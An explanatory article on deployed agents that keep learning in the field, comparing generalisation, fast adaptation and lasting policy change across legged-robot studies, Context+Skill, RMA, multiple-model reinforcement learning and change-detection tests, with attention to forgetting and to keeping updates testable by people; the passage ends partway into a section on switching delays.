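# Continual adaptation of deployed autonomous agents and the risks of behaviour that changes in the field

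## What changes when a deployed agent keeps learning

An autonomous agent takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include walking robots, learned controllers for machinery, and language-model agents that write code or operate a web browser. Developers usually train an agent, freeze it, test it and then release it. Some agents keep changing after release, either because they update themselves as they work or because their developers update them using records of that work. In-field change is a lasting change in a deployed agent's behaviour caused by either kind of update. It can keep an agent useful when conditions shift, but the agent now in use may differ from the one that passed the tests.

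### A heavier load and a slippery floor

Developers might train a walking delivery robot in simulation, with light parcels on dry floors. A customer might then load it with a 15 kg crate, and the robot might encounter oil on the ground halfway along its route.

The robot may cope without changing at all because its training was broad enough, which is called generalisation. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into motor commands, stays the same. The robot may instead adjust as it moves, which is called fast adaptation. Its software infers from the last few seconds of motion that the legs are carrying more, and the motors push harder. This adjustment depends on temporary internal state, so restarting the robot erases it. The remaining possibility is lasting change, where an update alters the policy itself and the robot starts the next day with different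 behaviour.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, in separate tests with a 15 kg load and on a slippery floor. Two of the policies never changed after training. One was trained on a narrow range of simulated loads and floors that included neither test condition, and the other on a wide range that included both. A third policy used rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which adds to the wide training a network that compresses recent sensor history into an estimate of current conditions.

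The last two approaches changed the policy permanently. In system identification, the researchers estimated load and friction from recorded motion and trained a policy in a simulator set to those values. In their own method, they used about 30 minutes of recorded motion to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, then fine-tuned the existing policy inside that model. The table gives the share of 10-second walking commands that each policy completed in simulation.

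| Approach | What changes after the original training | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training range | Nothing | 3% | 54% |
| Wide training range | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| RMA | A temporary estimate of conditions | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | The policy, for estimated conditions | 96% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning in a learned model | The policy, for recorded conditions | 97% | 99% |

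With the wide training range, the robot stayed up by walking on its knees, which the researchers scored as zero because the task was upright walking. System identification worked well for the load, but it estimated the floor's friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained with that estimate failed throughout.

In simulation, fast adaptation (RMA) trailed the fine-tuned policy by only four points on the slippery floor but by much more under the load, where its results also varied widely between training runs. On the physical robot, the fine-tuned policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil, while the narrow-range policy failed every time. Dai and colleagues report no physical trials of RMA, so the evidence that lasting change beats fast adaptation here comes from simulation.

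Successful fast adaptation happens within a task. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a legged robot pushed a basket whose mass changed partway through. The controller re-estimated the mass from how the basket responded, and the robot pushed harder. In a second trial, the robot pushed a box from smooth concrete onto turf. It stalled on the turf when its controller relied on an average friction value, but not when the controller kept re-estimating friction. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports a similar result for a four-legged robot with battery packs strapped to its trunk. With adaptation, the robot lowered its body and kept its feet on the ground for longer, though it still failed occasionally in the most extreme settings.

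The same distinction applies to language models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses persistence as the test for continual learning. A model that spends more computation on one question may answer it better, but the system is usually unchanged when the next question arrives. Continual learning saves something that affects later behaviour. Consolidation means turning a temporary adjustment into a lasting part of the agent.

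### Contexts, modules and forgetting

The crate and the oil are both contexts. A context is a condition, often hidden from the agent, that alters what its actions do or which action is right. Other examples are weather, wear and the user's identity. This meaning differs from a language model's context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. A module is a separable part of an agent that handles one context or one skill. It might be a small network, an add-on to a larger network, a tool or a file of written instructions. The context recogniser infers the current context and selects or adjusts modules to suit it. RMA's history network is a recogniser that adjusts a single policy. A delivery robot built from modules might instead have one gait for heavy loads and another for slick floors, with a recogniser switching between them.

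This arrangement is attractive because the robot's behaviour can change from one second to the next while every part stays as the developers tested it.

Lasting change gives that up, and it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. The same weights serve many abilities, so changing them to improve one can damage another. Researchers can measure forgetting by testing an ability right after the network learns it and again after later training, and checking for a drop. Tuning the delivery robot to carry a 15 kg crate, for example, could make it walk worse when empty. Dai and colleagues scored their fine-tuned policies under the conditions they had tuned them for, so their results don't show whether this happens.

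The more freely a network changes, the faster it learns, but it may also lose more of what it had already learned. No single setting of this trade-off between stability and plasticity suits every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight update methods on one small language model. One of them, a form of self-distillation, trains each new version while pulling it towards the outputs of the previous version. When the model moved through three unrelated subjects, this was the only method that left every final score at or above its starting level. But when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the same method's score on facts that had not changed fell by about half, from roughly 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

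### Which parts can change

Weights are only one of the places where an agent can store a change. In a language-model agent there are at least five:

- The weights of the model, or of a small add-on trained on top of it.
- Stored memory: notes, past conversations and records that sit outside the model and that the agent looks up when it needs them.
- Tools and skills, meaning programs or written procedures that the agent can call on.
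- The surrounding program, which holds the standing instructions and determines when to call the model and what to do with its output.
- Text carried forward in the context window, such as the conversation so far. This disappears with the session unless something copies it into the next one.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is typically reading from a separate database while its weights stay frozen.

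A wrong lesson is easier to find and remove when the agent stores it in a notes file than when training stores it in the weights. Suppose the agent has wrongly learned that the ramp behind the warehouse is always safe. A person can find that line in a notes file and delete it without changing the others. Training instead changes many weights slightly, each of which also affects other behaviour, and nobody has a dependable way to remove one lesson and leave the rest. The usual remedy is rollback, which restores an earlier saved version of the agent but also discards every good lesson learned since. Confining the new training to an add-on helps because developers can remove the whole add-on, but its contents are no easier to read.

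Keeping everything an agent learns as text has drawbacks. Hou and colleagues compare three places to store it. Weights take the most resources to change but give the steadiest recall. External memory is easy to write to and inspect, but it has no effect until the agent retrieves the right entry. The context window is the quickest to use and the most volatile. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a set of proposals for safety research, favours designs that people can read and edit, but predicts that some memories will be more efficient to store in weights.

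A change to an agent can do damage even when people can read it, because they may not notice what it displaced. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests one method that rewrites the model's standing instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% during the financial stage, then fell nearly all the way back after a stage on biology. On the Wikipedia test, the method was the best at picking up changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 because the rewriting process rewarded only the changed ones. These results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

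### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should not stop learning. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and call the usual practice of stopping after training "train-then-fix". Standard theory supports that practice because it assumes that the world responds to actions by fixed rules, so a best policy exists and learning can end once the agent reaches it. Behdin and colleagues instead assume that the world's response may depend on everything that has happened so far, and that the agent can never return to an earlier situation. They use Abel and colleagues' definition, under which a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

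Not every job meets that definition. A program that has solved checkers, for example, has nothing left to learn. The argument applies to what Behdin and colleagues call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot in practice reach the best policy and a reward signal keeps arriving after release. They see four sources of non-stationarity, or change in the problem itself, in such settings. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons, ageing hardware or markets. People revise what they want from the agent, perhaps because a safety rule has changed. Finally, the agent meets situations that were absent from its training, including rare disasters that it may in effect treat as impossible.

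A small experiment by Behdin and colleagues shows how freezing an agent's policy can hurt its performance. They took a standard exercise, swinging a hinged rod upright and balancing it, and simulated rust by adding a braking force that grew over 250,000 steps. One agent kept learning throughout. Every 30,000 steps, they also copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learner when the hinge stayed clean but fell behind when it rusted, because they had never learned the larger forces that a stiff joint needs. This pattern held across 30 runs. The exercise is a toy problem, but they also cite commercial systems that improved by learning in use, including Cursor's code completion and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders.

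The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the most valuable information for language models appears only in deployment, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model makes there, and that most of it is wasted if it is never used to update the weights. The essay also gives the opposing view that updating the weights might be unnecessary if a context window could hold six months of experience on the job.

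The safety objection to continued learning is that it gives up the advantages of a fixed policy. Developers can test a fixed policy before release, list the ways it fails and work out the limits of its performance. Those tests are unlikely to be exhaustive for a robot with cameras and a dozen joints, but the policy in use is at least the one they tested. Freezing the weights also stops the agent from learning harmful behaviour after release. As Transformer notes, if a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Once learning alters the weights, test results from before release become weaker evidence of how the agent will behave. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that these weights also hold the model's safety training.

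Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is also risky. As conditions move away from those of the test, the policy either degrades, possibly in dangerous ways, or needs people to repair it, which has its own risks.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks freezing an agent has no drawbacks, but it doesn't show that an agent which updates itself is safer than one that people retrain and test again. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but object that people decide when it happens and in which direction. A safety reviewer would want to keep those decisions in human hands. The two sides are closer than they may seem, since Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They also limit their claim to cases where the reward signal can be trusted, and note that a failing sensor can corrupt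 it.

Part of the dispute may be avoidable. Behdin and colleagues point out that whether a problem needs endless learning depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Their rusting-hinge test did not include a fixed policy that could infer how stiff the joint had become and adjust its force to match. Such a policy, trained across enough levels of rust, might have kept up without any lasting change, and its developers could have tested it in advance.

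It would still have needed a correct reading of the joint, and the friction estimate of 0.89 shows how badly a wrong reading can turn out. It also could not have handled rust beyond its training range, or an owner who wanted the rod to do something else. Is recognising contexts enough for an agent that has to keep working as its world changes? If not, what must designers add so that the agent can learn something new and keep what it already knew, and so that people can still test and correct it?

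## The Context+Skill design and what it leaves out

*Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context* (Tutum, Abdulquddos and Miikkulainen, 2020) describes a small game-playing agent with one part that tracks the context, one that reacts to the moment, and one that combines them. This design, called Context+Skill, is a useful test of how far recognising contexts can take an agent. The researchers developed it at the University of Texas at Austin, with funding from a lifelong-learning programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and they suggest that it can serve as a foundation for continual learning. The agent coped with conditions well outside its training, but it kept nothing it had picked up about them after the task ended.

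### A poker player that read its opponent

The idea came from poker, where the right move depends on the opponent as well as the cards. In *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li (2018) built a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em from three neural networks. The opponent module processed every action from every hand against the current opponent, and its memory was cleared only when the opponent changed. The game module processed only the current hand, and its memory was cleared before the next one. A decision network combined their outputs into one score for how aggressively to play, and handwritten rules turned that score into a fold, a call or a raise.

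Li evolved the program against four crude opponents. The best version raised at 99.4% of its opportunities in the first betting round against a player that folded to almost any raise. It folded 24.9% of the time when raised by a player whose bets reflected the strength of its cards, but only 4.9% against a habitual bluffer. The weights were the same in every match, so these differences came from the play fed into the networks. Against a player that never folded, the evolved programs won about 40 big blinds per hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Slumbot 2016, a leading program designed to be hard to exploit, won fewer than three per hand against the same player.

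Tutum and colleagues describe the poker work as generalising to opponents much stronger than any in training, but Li's first version lost to Slumbot 2016 by 0.43 big blinds per hand, and still lost by 0.12 after Li added handwritten limits on its bets. Only a redesigned second version drew level with Slumbot's 2017 successor.

### One time step, from sensors to action

Tutum and colleagues had the agent adapt to changing physics instead of an opponent. In Flappy Ball, their extension of the phone game Flappy Bird, a ball must pass through gaps in a series of pipes. It can flap upward, flap forward, do both or glide, while gravity pulls it down and drag slows it. The strengths of the upward flap, forward flap, gravity and drag can all change between episodes, and the agent is not told when they do.

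At each time step the agent receives six numbers: its height, its horizontal and vertical speeds, the distance to the nearest pipe, and the heights of that pipe's upper and lower parts. The same six numbers go to two modules.

- The Skill module is a feedforward network, which means that information passes straight through it and nothing remains for the next step. It produces five numbers.
- The Context module is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It combines the six readings with an internal state left over from the previous step, updates that state and produces ten numbers. Learned gates control what it stores, discards and passes on.
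- The Controller, another feedforward network, turns those fifteen numbers into two outputs, one for each kind of flap.

The whole step fits in three lines:

sₜ = S(xₜ)

(hₜ, cₜ) = C(xₜ, hₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁)

aₜ = K(sₜ, hₜ)

Here x is the sensor reading, s the Skill output, h the Context output, c the LSTM's internal store and a the action. Only the middle line carries information over from earlier steps. If gravity is weak, the Skill module receives a height and a speed that could occur under any gravity, but the Context module can detect that the ball has been falling too slowly for several steps.

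An evolutionary algorithm set all 1,207 weights of the three networks together. In every generation, 96 candidate networks played 20 episodes each. The algorithm ranked them on pipes passed and on collisions, then bred the next generation by mixing and randomly altering the weights of the better ones. It stopped once a candidate averaged at least 22 pipes with no more than 0.01 collisions. Selection depended on how well the whole agent flew, so the Context module was never explicitly trained to represent gravity or drag.

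### What the agent could handle

Tutum and colleagues also tested the design in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied one physical parameter at a time within a narrow range during training, then varied all the parameters at once over a wider range during testing.

| Simulator | What varied | Training range | Test range | Evolution runs | Test episodes per network |
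|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | Both flaps, gravity, drag | ±20% | ±75% | 6 | 30,000 |
| LunarLander | Main engine, side engines, mass | ±10% | ±50% | 5 | 24,000 |
| CARLA | Steering and torque response | ±15% | ±35% | 1 | 1,225 |

They compared the full network with two reduced versions, one without the Context module (skill-only) and one without the Skill module (context-only). In Flappy Ball and LunarLander, the full network did much better than either on both safety and performance. The full network's size doesn't explain this result, because a skill-only network enlarged to the same number of weights generalised worse than the smaller one, apparently because it overfitted its training conditions.

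One Flappy Ball setting shows how the full network played differently from the two reduced ones. Forward flaps were 75% stronger than normal, while upward flaps, gravity and drag were all at 58% of normal, so the ball sped up easily and was slow to come down. The full network passed all 21 pipes, while the skill-only network hit five and the context-only network hit six. Before the fifth pipe, both reduced networks flapped up and forward, rose too high and couldn't descend in time, whereas the full network held off flapping and let the weak gravity bring the ball down to the gap. Tutum and colleagues chose this setting for analysis, so it illustrates the wider result but adds little to it.

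The driving results are weaker. The safety measures were how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and how much its steering wobbled. The full network kept to the lane much better than the skill-only network but wobbled about as much. Compared with the context-only network, it wobbled much less but kept to the lane no better, and perhaps slightly worse. It got closer to its destination than either. Because CARLA takes so much computing, each design was evolved only once. Evolution is random, so a second run might have ranked the networks differently. The 1,225 test episodes don't reduce that uncertainty, since they all test the same three evolved networks.

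The comparisons also leave out an obvious alternative, an agent trained on the wide range from the start. Tutum and colleagues object to that approach because developers can't anticipate every situation. They may be right, but their tests show only that the two modules together extrapolate better than either alone.

### Why the module outputs hardly moved

Tutum and colleagues checked whether the Context module's output changes substantially when gravity changes, which the Controller could then use to adjust. They compared module outputs in the difficult Flappy Ball setting with outputs under normal physics, compressing each module's output to two dimensions and measuring the mean squared change.

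They found the opposite. In the full network, the Context output changed by 0.004 and 0.003 on its two dimensions, and the Skill output by 0.007 and 0.018. The changes were larger in the reduced networks, at 0.139 and 0.061 in the context-only network and 0.414 and 0.088 in the skill-only network. They attribute this to the two modules evolving together and learning to standardise their outputs, so that the Controller kept receiving familiar inputs when the physics changed. In the reduced networks, new physics produced outputs that the Controller had not learned to handle.

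Some of the gap may have a simpler cause. The reduced networks flew badly, so their sensors reported heights and speeds that a well-flown ball would never reach, and any network would produce strange outputs from such inputs. The analysis also covers only one setting.

If the explanation is right, the Context output may be excellent for flying the ball but useless for lasting adaptation, because the agent couldn't use it to look up how the ball flew in the same context before. This is an inference, not something Tutum and colleagues claim. An agent that stores what it learns under each context needs a label that differs between contexts and is the same each time a context returns. Evolution seems to have favoured an output that stays the same whatever the context, which would not identify the context. Similarly, nobody could work out the mains voltage from the steady output of a voltage regulator.

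Information about the current gravity may still be present. Small differences can be consistent enough to tell contexts apart, and the LSTM's internal store, which the Controller does not receive directly, might clearly encode gravity. Training a simple classifier to recover gravity from either the differences or the internal store would show whether the information is there.

### Rapid motor adaptation

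*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) divides the work in much the same way for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg but, unlike Context+Skill, specifies what the recogniser should represent. Training had two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, an encoder received 17 facts about the simulated world, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, and compressed them into eight numbers. The walking policy learned by reinforcement learning to use those numbers along with its sensor readings. A real robot has no access to the 17 facts, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learned to predict the eight numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and actions. Kumar and colleagues collected its training data while the robot walked using the module's own estimates, including poor ones, so that the module would also learn from bad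 walking. On the physical robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

The split improved performance in simulated tests where conditions changed mid-walk. The robot succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% when the adaptation module was switched off and 76.2% when the policy received the true conditions. A version that tried to estimate the physical quantities succeeded only 56.5% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took in the whole history without separate modules, but the robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly. The physical robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training had only included loads up to 6 kg.

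RMA's estimate looks more like a usable label than the Context output does. In one trial on oil that Kumar and colleagues examined closely, two of the estimate's eight numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted after it recovered its stride, for as long as the floor was slippery. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that the estimate only has to lead to the right action, even if it isn't true, and that different physical conditions can have identical effects on what the robot senses. A weak motor and a heavy load might therefore get the same label. That could be good enough for choosing a gait, but a maintenance engineer would want to know which it was.

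### Is it a foundation for continual learning?

Tutum and colleagues argue that Context+Skill provides a foundation for further learning by making a rapid initial adjustment. Kumar and colleagues note that a robot without a workable policy may fall and damage itself before it has collected even three to five minutes of walking data. By contrast, an agent that copes immediately can stay in service long enough to gather the experience needed for slower, lasting updates.

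The design includes very little of that further learning, though. Tutum and Miikkulainen (2020) kept the networks fixed throughout testing in the first version of the work, *Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context*. The Context module's memory carries over between episodes within a task, but the procedure wipes it when a new task begins. If the ball meets weak gravity on Monday and again on Friday, with other tasks in between, it starts Friday with the same weights and blank memory as on Monday. The agent adapts quickly within a task, but both papers leave how to turn generalisation into "a permanent ability" to future research.

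To keep learning after deployment, the agent would also need a different method from the one that trained it. One generation in Flappy Ball takes 1,920 episodes (96 networks playing 20 each), and training could run for up to 2,500 generations. Many of the early candidates crash constantly, which is harmless in a game but would wreck a robot.

The modules would also be hard to update one at a time, even though the design separates recognition from action. They evolved together, and the Controller depends on the standardised inputs that the other two provide, so retraining the Context module alone could leave the Controller with signals it has never received. There is also only one Skill module, so the agent has no set of stored skills to add to.

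### Four missing parts

To learn lastingly in the field, an agent of this kind would need at least four things that Context+Skill lacks.

- Novelty detection, a way of noticing that the present context is unlike any the agent has met. The Context module produces ten numbers for any input, whether gravity has halved or a sensor has jammed, and none of them means "unfamiliar". Even finding where one task ends and another begins in a continuous stream of data is a hard problem, as Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, explain.
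- Storage, a place to keep what the agent has found out about a context until that context returns.
- Consolidation of the agent's temporary adjustments, without damage to its other abilities.
- An acceptance test, the check that a proposed change has to pass before the agent keeps it. Training had one, since no candidate could become the final Flappy Ball agent without meeting the limits on pipes and collisions. Nothing plays that role after release. A test for lasting changes would also have to cover the old conditions, because an update that helps in weak gravity might ruin flight in normal gravity.

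Adding only some of these could make matters worse. For example, an agent with consolidation but no acceptance test could permanently adopt a bad habit from a run that succeeded by luck.

The poker work had already introduced a limited form of storage. Li's second version kept a tree of betting sequences for the current opponent. It added a branch for each new sequence, and after each hand it updated its counts of how often the opponent had later folded and how strong the opponent's cards had turned out to be. People could read these records, and they let the program pick up an opponent's complicated habits without a larger network. This version drew level with Slumbot 2017, but Li had also changed how the program chose its moves, so the result can't be attributed to the tree alone. The program started each match with an empty tree. Saving the tree for a rematch would be easy, but the program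 would then need to recognise the opponent.

### Drifting sensors and later work

Gas sensor readings drift irreversibly as the sensors age, and the usual remedy is to recalibrate them repeatedly with fresh data. The Texas group also applied Context+Skill to this problem, treating drift as the context and odour identification as the skill. They trained a network on the history of changes to predict future contexts. On an industrial dataset, the network did better than standard methods that ignored drift or combined several models.

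A library of old contexts would be of limited use to such a sensor because its past conditions won't return. The sensor has to extrapolate a trend, which it can do without lasting change as long as the trend continues. If it begins to age in a new way, the training history can no longer be used to predict how it will change.

More recent work has started to fill the gaps. Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning of their two-legged robot was a form of consolidation, but the researchers did the remaining parts themselves, choosing the new conditions, collecting the recordings and running the trials that showed whether the new policy worked.

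*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026), from a different group, proposes a system that does more of its learning on the device. It joins a spiking neural network, whose units communicate through brief pulses as some brain cells do, to a second spiking network called a reservoir. The spiking network can learn a little from each pulse, so the system can adjust to drift while it runs, without stopping to retrain on a batch of collected data.

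Continuous adjustment of this kind leaves less opportunity to check a change before it takes effect. A slow gas leak and an ageing sensor can both make the readings rise gradually. If the system treated the leak as sensor drift, it could learn to cancel out the signal it was meant to detect.

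## Recognising a known situation and noticing a new one

An agent can recognise its situation by storing several models of how its surroundings behave and checking which one currently predicts best. A delivery robot might have one model of walking on dry concrete and another of walking on oil. Several times a second, both models predict how the robot's body will move, and the robot compares the predictions with its sensor readings. If the oil model's predictions are closer, the robot is probably on oil and should use the gait that goes with that model. The same model should predict best whenever the robot meets oil again, which gives the agent a stable label for that surface, something Context+Skill doesn't provide. However, one model will always predict better than the other, even on a floor that neither fits.

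### Giving control to the model that errs least

*Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of modules, each with a prediction model and a controller. A number called the responsibility signal sets each module's share of control. The idea for the signal comes from Wolpert and Kawato's similar 1998 model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

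If each model's errors follow a bell curve of width σ, the responsibility of module i is:

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here eᵢ is the difference between module i's prediction and the observation. The top of the fraction measures how well that module fits, and the bottom adds up the fits of all the modules, so the responsibilities always sum to one. If σ is 1, the dry-floor model is off by 0.5 and the oil model is off by 2.0, then their fits are 0.88 and 0.14, and their responsibilities are about 0.87 and 0.13. The formula is Bayes' rule with every module equally likely beforehand. An agent with reason to expect a particular context can first multiply each fit by a prior probability.

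Each module's predictor and controller also learn from the latest step in proportion to the module's responsibility, so a module learns mostly from situations it already predicts well. Modules can therefore specialise without anyone labelling the contexts.

Doya and colleagues tested this in a simulated hunt on a small grid, where the prey ran in one of four diagonal directions and the hunter wasn't told which. Each of the four modules came to specialise in one direction, and the hunter caught its prey in nearly the fewest possible steps. A system that chose modules by their estimates of future reward did no better than ordinary learning without modules. Doya and colleagues suggest that this is because the expected reward from distant prey is about the same whichever way it runs, whereas its direction of movement can be observed immediately.

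Their other test was to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The pendulum stayed the same for 50 trials, then alternated with one ten times as long and a fifth of the mass. At first the four modules kept adjusting to every change, and the system failed with the new pendulum and got worse with the old one. After about 80 trials, different modules had specialised in each pendulum, and the system could swing up both. The old skill suffered in the meantime because the number of modules was fixed, so learning the new pendulum meant changing modules that were already in use.

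Two features of the design would matter more outside a simulation. The system's action is a weighted average of what the controllers propose, which works for the force on a pendulum but could send a robot straight into an obstacle if one module would steer left around it and another would steer right. The responsibilities also depend only on predicted movement, so they would not change if the robot's owner decided that it must stop crossing the lawn, because the grass would behave as before.

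### When none of the models fits

Suppose now that the robot steps onto loose gravel, where the dry-floor model is off by 3 and the oil model by 4. Both fits are very poor, at about 0.011 and 0.0003. The dry-floor model still gets a responsibility of about 0.97, because the formula divides each fit by the total, so only their relative size matters. The robot would walk on gravel as if it were concrete. It would also train its dry-floor module on gravel at nearly full strength, which could spoil a module that had worked well.

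*Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) describes a method called RL-CD, in which the agent keeps a running score of how well each of its models has predicted recent events, including rewards. The agent acts on the model with the best score. If even that score falls below a fixed minimum, the agent creates a new model and starts learning with that one instead. Because the scores include reward predictions, RL-CD can also detect some changes in what people want, provided that the reward signal reflects them.

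The minimum score has to suit the amount of noise in the readings. If it is too strict, the agent creates a new model after every patch of bad readings, but if it is too lenient, a robot keeps treating gravel as concrete. A new model in RL-CD also starts with nothing learned, which is a more serious problem for a robot about to fall than for an agent in a grid world.

A probabilistic alternative is to let "something new" compete with the stored models. The usual way to set its prior probability is the Chinese restaurant process, which takes its name from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Each arriving customer tends to join a table in proportion to the number of people already there, but has some chance of starting a new one. If the agent has made n observations and assigned nᵢ of them to context i, the priors are:

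P(context i) = nᵢ / (n + α)

P(new context) = α / (n + α)

The designer chooses α, and a larger value makes new contexts more likely. With α at 1 and nine earlier observations, five on dry floor and four on oil, the priors are 0.5 for dry floor, 0.4 for oil and 0.1 for a new context. A new model hasn't learned anything specific, so it spreads its predictions broadly. In this example, it gives any plausible reading a likelihood of 0.1, compared with 1 for a perfect prediction from a stored model. The table shows what happens on the gravel.

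| Model | Error | Prior | Fit | Prior × fit | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 3 | 0.5 | 0.0111 | 0.0056 | 35% |
| Oil | 4 | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| New | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 64% |

The new model receives the largest share. With the earlier errors of 0.5 and 2.0, it would have received only 2%, so including it does little harm when a stored model fits.

The prior for a new context shrinks as the agent gains experience. After 999 observations in the same proportions, it is 0.001, and the same reading on gravel would give the new model a probability of less than 2%. The new model would need three such readings in a row to pass 50%. This delay is small if the readings are independent, because ten times as much experience adds only about one more reading.

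### Simulated robots that add their own models

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) uses this prior in MOLe, a method that lets simulated robots keep learning while they move. MOLe starts with one model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, and can add others. At every step it calculates how probable each model is, updates each one in proportion to its probability, and prepares a provisional new model. It keeps the new model only if that model is more probable than all the others. A planner uses the most probable model to choose actions. MOLe fits the new model on one set of data and judges it on another, so the new model isn't kept just for memorising the latest readings.

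New models in MOLe start from weights produced by meta-learning. The researchers had trained the network on many related tasks so that a few updates could adapt it to another. Meta-learning proved essential, as networks with ordinary training performed poorly on difficult slopes even when they kept updating.

In one test, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah alternated between normal operation and a crippled leg every 500 steps. MOLe created a new model when the leg failed and returned to the old one when the leg recovered, without storing past data or receiving labels. Keeping separate models also helped a six-legged crawler. Nagabandi and colleagues compared MOLe with a method that continually updated a single model, in trials that included straight walking, turning and leg failures. The two methods were within 10% of each other during the first stretch of normal walking,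 but in the last stretch the single model's performance was 200% lower because it had fitted itself to the most recent conditions. In a related test, MOLe got better at both normal and crippled walking each time they came back.

MOLe's contexts don't always match the ones a person would name. When the half-cheetah ran up and down hills, MOLe used one model throughout, apparently because meta-learning had made the slopes similar enough for a single model to handle. This is efficient, but an operator couldn't use the model labels to tell when the robot was on steep ground.

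### How people recognise contexts

People face the same problem when they handle tools and objects. The review *Structuring the World* points out that they rarely know for certain whether the context has changed, or whether a changed context is new or familiar. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) proposes a theory called COIN, short for contextual inference, in which people work out the probable context and use it to create, update and express their memories of movements.

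COIN works similarly to the responsibility signal. According to *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, it keeps a separate estimate of the disturbance to the movement for each context. It weights each estimate by the probability of its context to produce the motor command, and uses the same probabilities to scale learning. It can also infer that a context is new.

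In spontaneous recovery, a movement that someone seems to have unlearned comes back without practice. According to Columbia University's account of the research, scientists usually explain this with two learning processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and another that does both slowly. COIN explains it with a single process, in which the old memory survives and returns when the person comes to believe that the old context is back. In experiments, Heald and colleagues also confirmed the theory's predictions that the right trigger could evoke this recovery and that how much people learn from a single trial would depend on the context.

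A person's behaviour can therefore change either because they learn something new or because they express existing memories differently, as Heald and colleagues emphasise. An observer would find it hard to tell which had happened, in a person or in a robot with several stored models. A bad habit that no longer appears in the robot's test results may still be stored, and could return when the recogniser next selects its context.

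### How quickly to react

One surprising reading may be noise, so an agent needs a rule for how much evidence should count as a change. A common one is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is how far the latest prediction error exceeds its usual average, in standard deviations. The allowance k, often 0.5, lowers the sum when errors are normal. When errors stay high, the sum grows, and the test raises an alarm once the sum passes a threshold h.

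Suppose a change raises the average error by one standard deviation. With h at 4, standard approximations give a detection delay of about 8 readings and a false alarm about every 340 readings. With h at 8, the delay doubles to about 16 readings, but false alarms come only about every 19,000. A robot that takes ten readings a second would then detect the change in about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8, and would have a false alarm about every half hour instead of every 34 seconds. That is still about 15 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Raising h to 12 would reduce them to about one every 29 hours, but the robot would spend nearly two and a half seconds on the oil before it reacted. These figures assume independent readings, but real sensor errors tend to come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent.

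In *Minimum-delay Adaptation In Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning Via Online High-confidence Change-point Detection*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) apply this kind of test to reinforcement learning. They note that most earlier methods relied on strong assumptions, such as advance knowledge of the number of contexts or the boundaries between them.

Tests like these work best when a context holds steady for a while and then changes abruptly. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* argues that many real problems have this pattern, including changing terrain and fluctuating network bandwidth. Gradual change is harder to detect. If the average error rises by less than k, the sum keeps falling back towards zero. A model that continues to learn may also follow a slow change so closely that its errors never grow, which is how the drifting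 gas sensor could learn to cancel out a leak.

### Switching late, switching too often and failing to tell

An agent that switches modules late acts with the wrong one until it notices the change. If it learns as it goes, it also trains that module on data from the wrong context.

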